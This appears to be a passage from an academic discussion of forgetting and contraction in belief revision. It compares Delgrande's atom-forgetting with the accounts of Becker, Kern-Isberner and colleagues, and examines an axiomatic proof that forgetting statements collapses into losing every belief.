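Forgetting an atom leaves the other atoms unchanged, so it can break a law that connects them. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of her two keys fits the office door (p ↔ ¬s), where s means that the small key fits and p means that the other one does. She knows p, and therefore ¬s. When she forgets p, she adds a world where both p and s are false, so she now considers it possible that neither key fits. She has lost the law, which she had no reason to doubt. She still believes ¬s, which she may have believed only because of p, so she would not bother to try the small key.

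A ranking can prevent this by placing worlds that break the law below those that obey it. Contraction then adds the world where the small key fits, and she still knows that one of the keys fits. Contraction without a ranking has the same result if the model contains only worlds that obey the law.

The examples of forgetting so far have avoided the problem by writing "the small key fits the office door" as ¬p instead of giving it its own atom. One general remedy, then, is to choose atoms that can vary independently. Another is to forget p and s together and then remove the worlds that break the law, which leaves one world for each key. Both remedies require someone to identify the law in advance.

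Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, give the example of an agent who has seen an animal and believes three laws: penguins are birds, flying animals are birds but not penguins, and birds that cannot fly are penguins. Three kinds of animal fit these laws: a penguin, a flying bird, and an animal that neither flies nor is a bird. After she forgets the atom "penguin", six descriptions fit, including a penguin that flies and a penguin that is not a bird. She still believes that flying animals are birds, because that part of the second law does not mention penguins. If forgetting removes the word from her language, losing the laws about penguins is harmless, since she can no longer say anything about penguins. But an agent who still has the concept, and has only forgotten whether this animal was a penguin, should remember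 that penguins are birds.

A defender of forgetting could reply that the choice of atoms need not be arbitrary, because it may reflect how an agent stores her information. In the earlier example, Abe and Bob both believe that their party will support a subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith will vote for it (q), but only Bob infers q from p and p ↔ q. If we describe Abe's beliefs with the atoms p and q, and Bob's with p and p ↔ q, then forgetting p gives the right result for both. Abe still believes Smith will vote for the subsidy, and Bob still believes she will vote with her party.

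This reply works as long as an agent's separate pieces of information can vary independently, as atoms must, but often they can't. If someone has learned p, q and p ↔ q from three sources, any two of these imply the third, so they cannot all be atoms. Forgetting p as an atom makes her lose p ↔ q as well, although nothing has happened to her source for it. Abe and Bob also could not appear in the same model, because the atoms of a Kripke model are the same for everyone. The atoms can record how one agent stores her information in simple cases, but a belief base or a history of observations records it more accurately.

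### Is contraction a kind of forgetting?

Nayak and colleagues contrast erasure and forgetting with a line from the nursery rhyme about Cock Robin. Erasure determines what to believe if you can no longer support the belief that the cook killed Cock Robin, while forgetting determines what to believe if your language has no concept of killing.

Delgrande reserves the word "forgetting" for the loss of a concept. To show that forgetting is unsuitable for removing a claim, he imagines a knowledge base which states that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry bushes flower. The climate changes, and the birds now arrive with the blackcurrants. If we forgot hummingbirds and salmonberries to correct this, we would also lose everything we knew about the birds' size and colouring. In his view, forgetting is related to contraction as expansion, the plain addition of a sentence, is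 related to revision. Forgetting and expansion each have a unique result, but they are too drastic to replace contraction and revision.

He suggests that people who speak of forgetting a fact φ really mean contraction by φ followed by contraction by ¬φ, one of which will have no effect. This does not describe [‡p]. In case two, the agent believes neither p nor ¬p, so both contractions leave her beliefs unchanged, but [‡p] removes the link between the locks. The double contraction is closer to the conditional version of forgetting whether, which acts only if the agent knows p or knows ¬p. [‡p] fits neither of his categories well, because it leaves the language intact but violates a basic postulate of contraction. He allows that erasure may be the right operation for removing a fact when the world changes. Symmetric erasure matches [‡p] on both cases in the table, even though the lock on the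 agent's office door has not changed.

Other researchers use the word "forgetting" more broadly. Eiter and Kern-Isberner distinguish forgetting part of the vocabulary, such as everything about white wine, from forgetting a statement, such as that white wine goes well with fish. They identify forgetting a statement with AGM contraction and warn readers not to confuse the two types of forgetting.

In 2019 Christoph Beierle and colleagues, including Kern-Isberner, described several kinds of forgetting found in everyday thought, with contraction among them. According to a summary by Becker and colleagues, all the kinds operate on functions that give each world a rank from 0 upwards, with the most plausible worlds at rank 0. Only one kind, called focussing, concerns vocabulary. An agent who focusses on some atoms temporarily ignores the rest, perhaps to answer a question more efficiently.

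The formal version of focussing is marginalisation, an operation familiar from probability theory. To remove p, we describe worlds by the remaining atoms only and give each shorter description the lowest rank of any full world that fits it. Becker and colleagues prove that the agent then believes exactly the sentences in Delgrande's forget(Γ, p), so two agents with the same beliefs but different rankings still have the same beliefs after marginalisation. The ranking itself survives in reduced form, so the agent keeps her conditional beliefs about the remaining atoms. On this view, Delgrande's account correctly describes one kind of forgetting but wrongly treats it as the only kind.

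### What happens when the axioms apply to statements

Delgrande regards the general properties of his operation as the right ones for forgetting. Becker and colleagues test this by translating them into six axioms for forgetting statements. Their proof that the axioms fail relies mainly on three of them:

- **Inclusion:** if φ implies ψ, then forgetting ψ and then φ has the same result as forgetting φ.
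- **Combination:** forgetting φ ∨ ψ has the same result as forgetting φ and then ψ.
- **Success:** after forgetting φ, the agent does not believe φ, unless it is a tautology.

Inclusion and combination come from Delgrande. In his version, forgetting some atoms and then a larger set containing them gives the same result as forgetting only the larger set. Forgetting two sets in turn gives the same result as forgetting their union. Success was added because someone who forgets a statement keeps the words to express it.

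Now let the agent forget p ∧ q:

1. Since p ∧ q implies p, inclusion says that this has the same result as forgetting p and then p ∧ q.
2. By combination, that is the same as forgetting p ∨ (p ∧ q).
3. This statement is equivalent to p, and the axioms imply that equivalent statements have the same effect. So forgetting p ∧ q is the same as forgetting p.

By the same argument, forgetting p ∧ q is also the same as forgetting q, so forgetting p and forgetting q have the same result. Since p and q could be any two statements, it makes no difference what the agent forgets. By success, forgetting anything makes her lose every belief that is not a tautology. An agent who forgot which key fits her office would also forget which floor the office is on.

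Becker and colleagues conclude that Delgrande's properties suit the forgetting of atoms but not of statements. Their proof is correct, but it depends on how they translate set inclusion and union into relations between statements. In the inclusion axiom, they translate the larger set as the stronger statement. In the combination axiom, they translate the union of two sets as a disjunction, which is weaker than either of its parts. These translations conflict, because a set that contains another is also the union of the two.

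If we translate the union as a conjunction instead, the axioms are compatible again and no longer force the agent to lose everything. One operation that satisfies all six simply adds every ¬φ-world, whether or not the agent believed φ. Forgetting φ and then ψ adds all the worlds where at least one of them is false, which are exactly the worlds where φ ∧ ψ is false. In case one, an agent who forgets p in this way still knows p → q. This operation is full meet contraction without the requirement that the agent first believe φ. It discards far too much to be a good account of forgetting, but it is not trivial.

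Becker and colleagues rejected conjunction because an agent can forget p ∧ q by losing only one of the two facts. This is how [‡(p ∧ q)] works for an agent who knows both. Statements do differ from atoms here, because forgetting the statement p ∧ q leaves open which fact to lose, while forgetting the atoms p and q means losing both. Becker and colleagues plan to investigate which of Delgrande's properties would have to change before one set of axioms could cover both atoms and statements.
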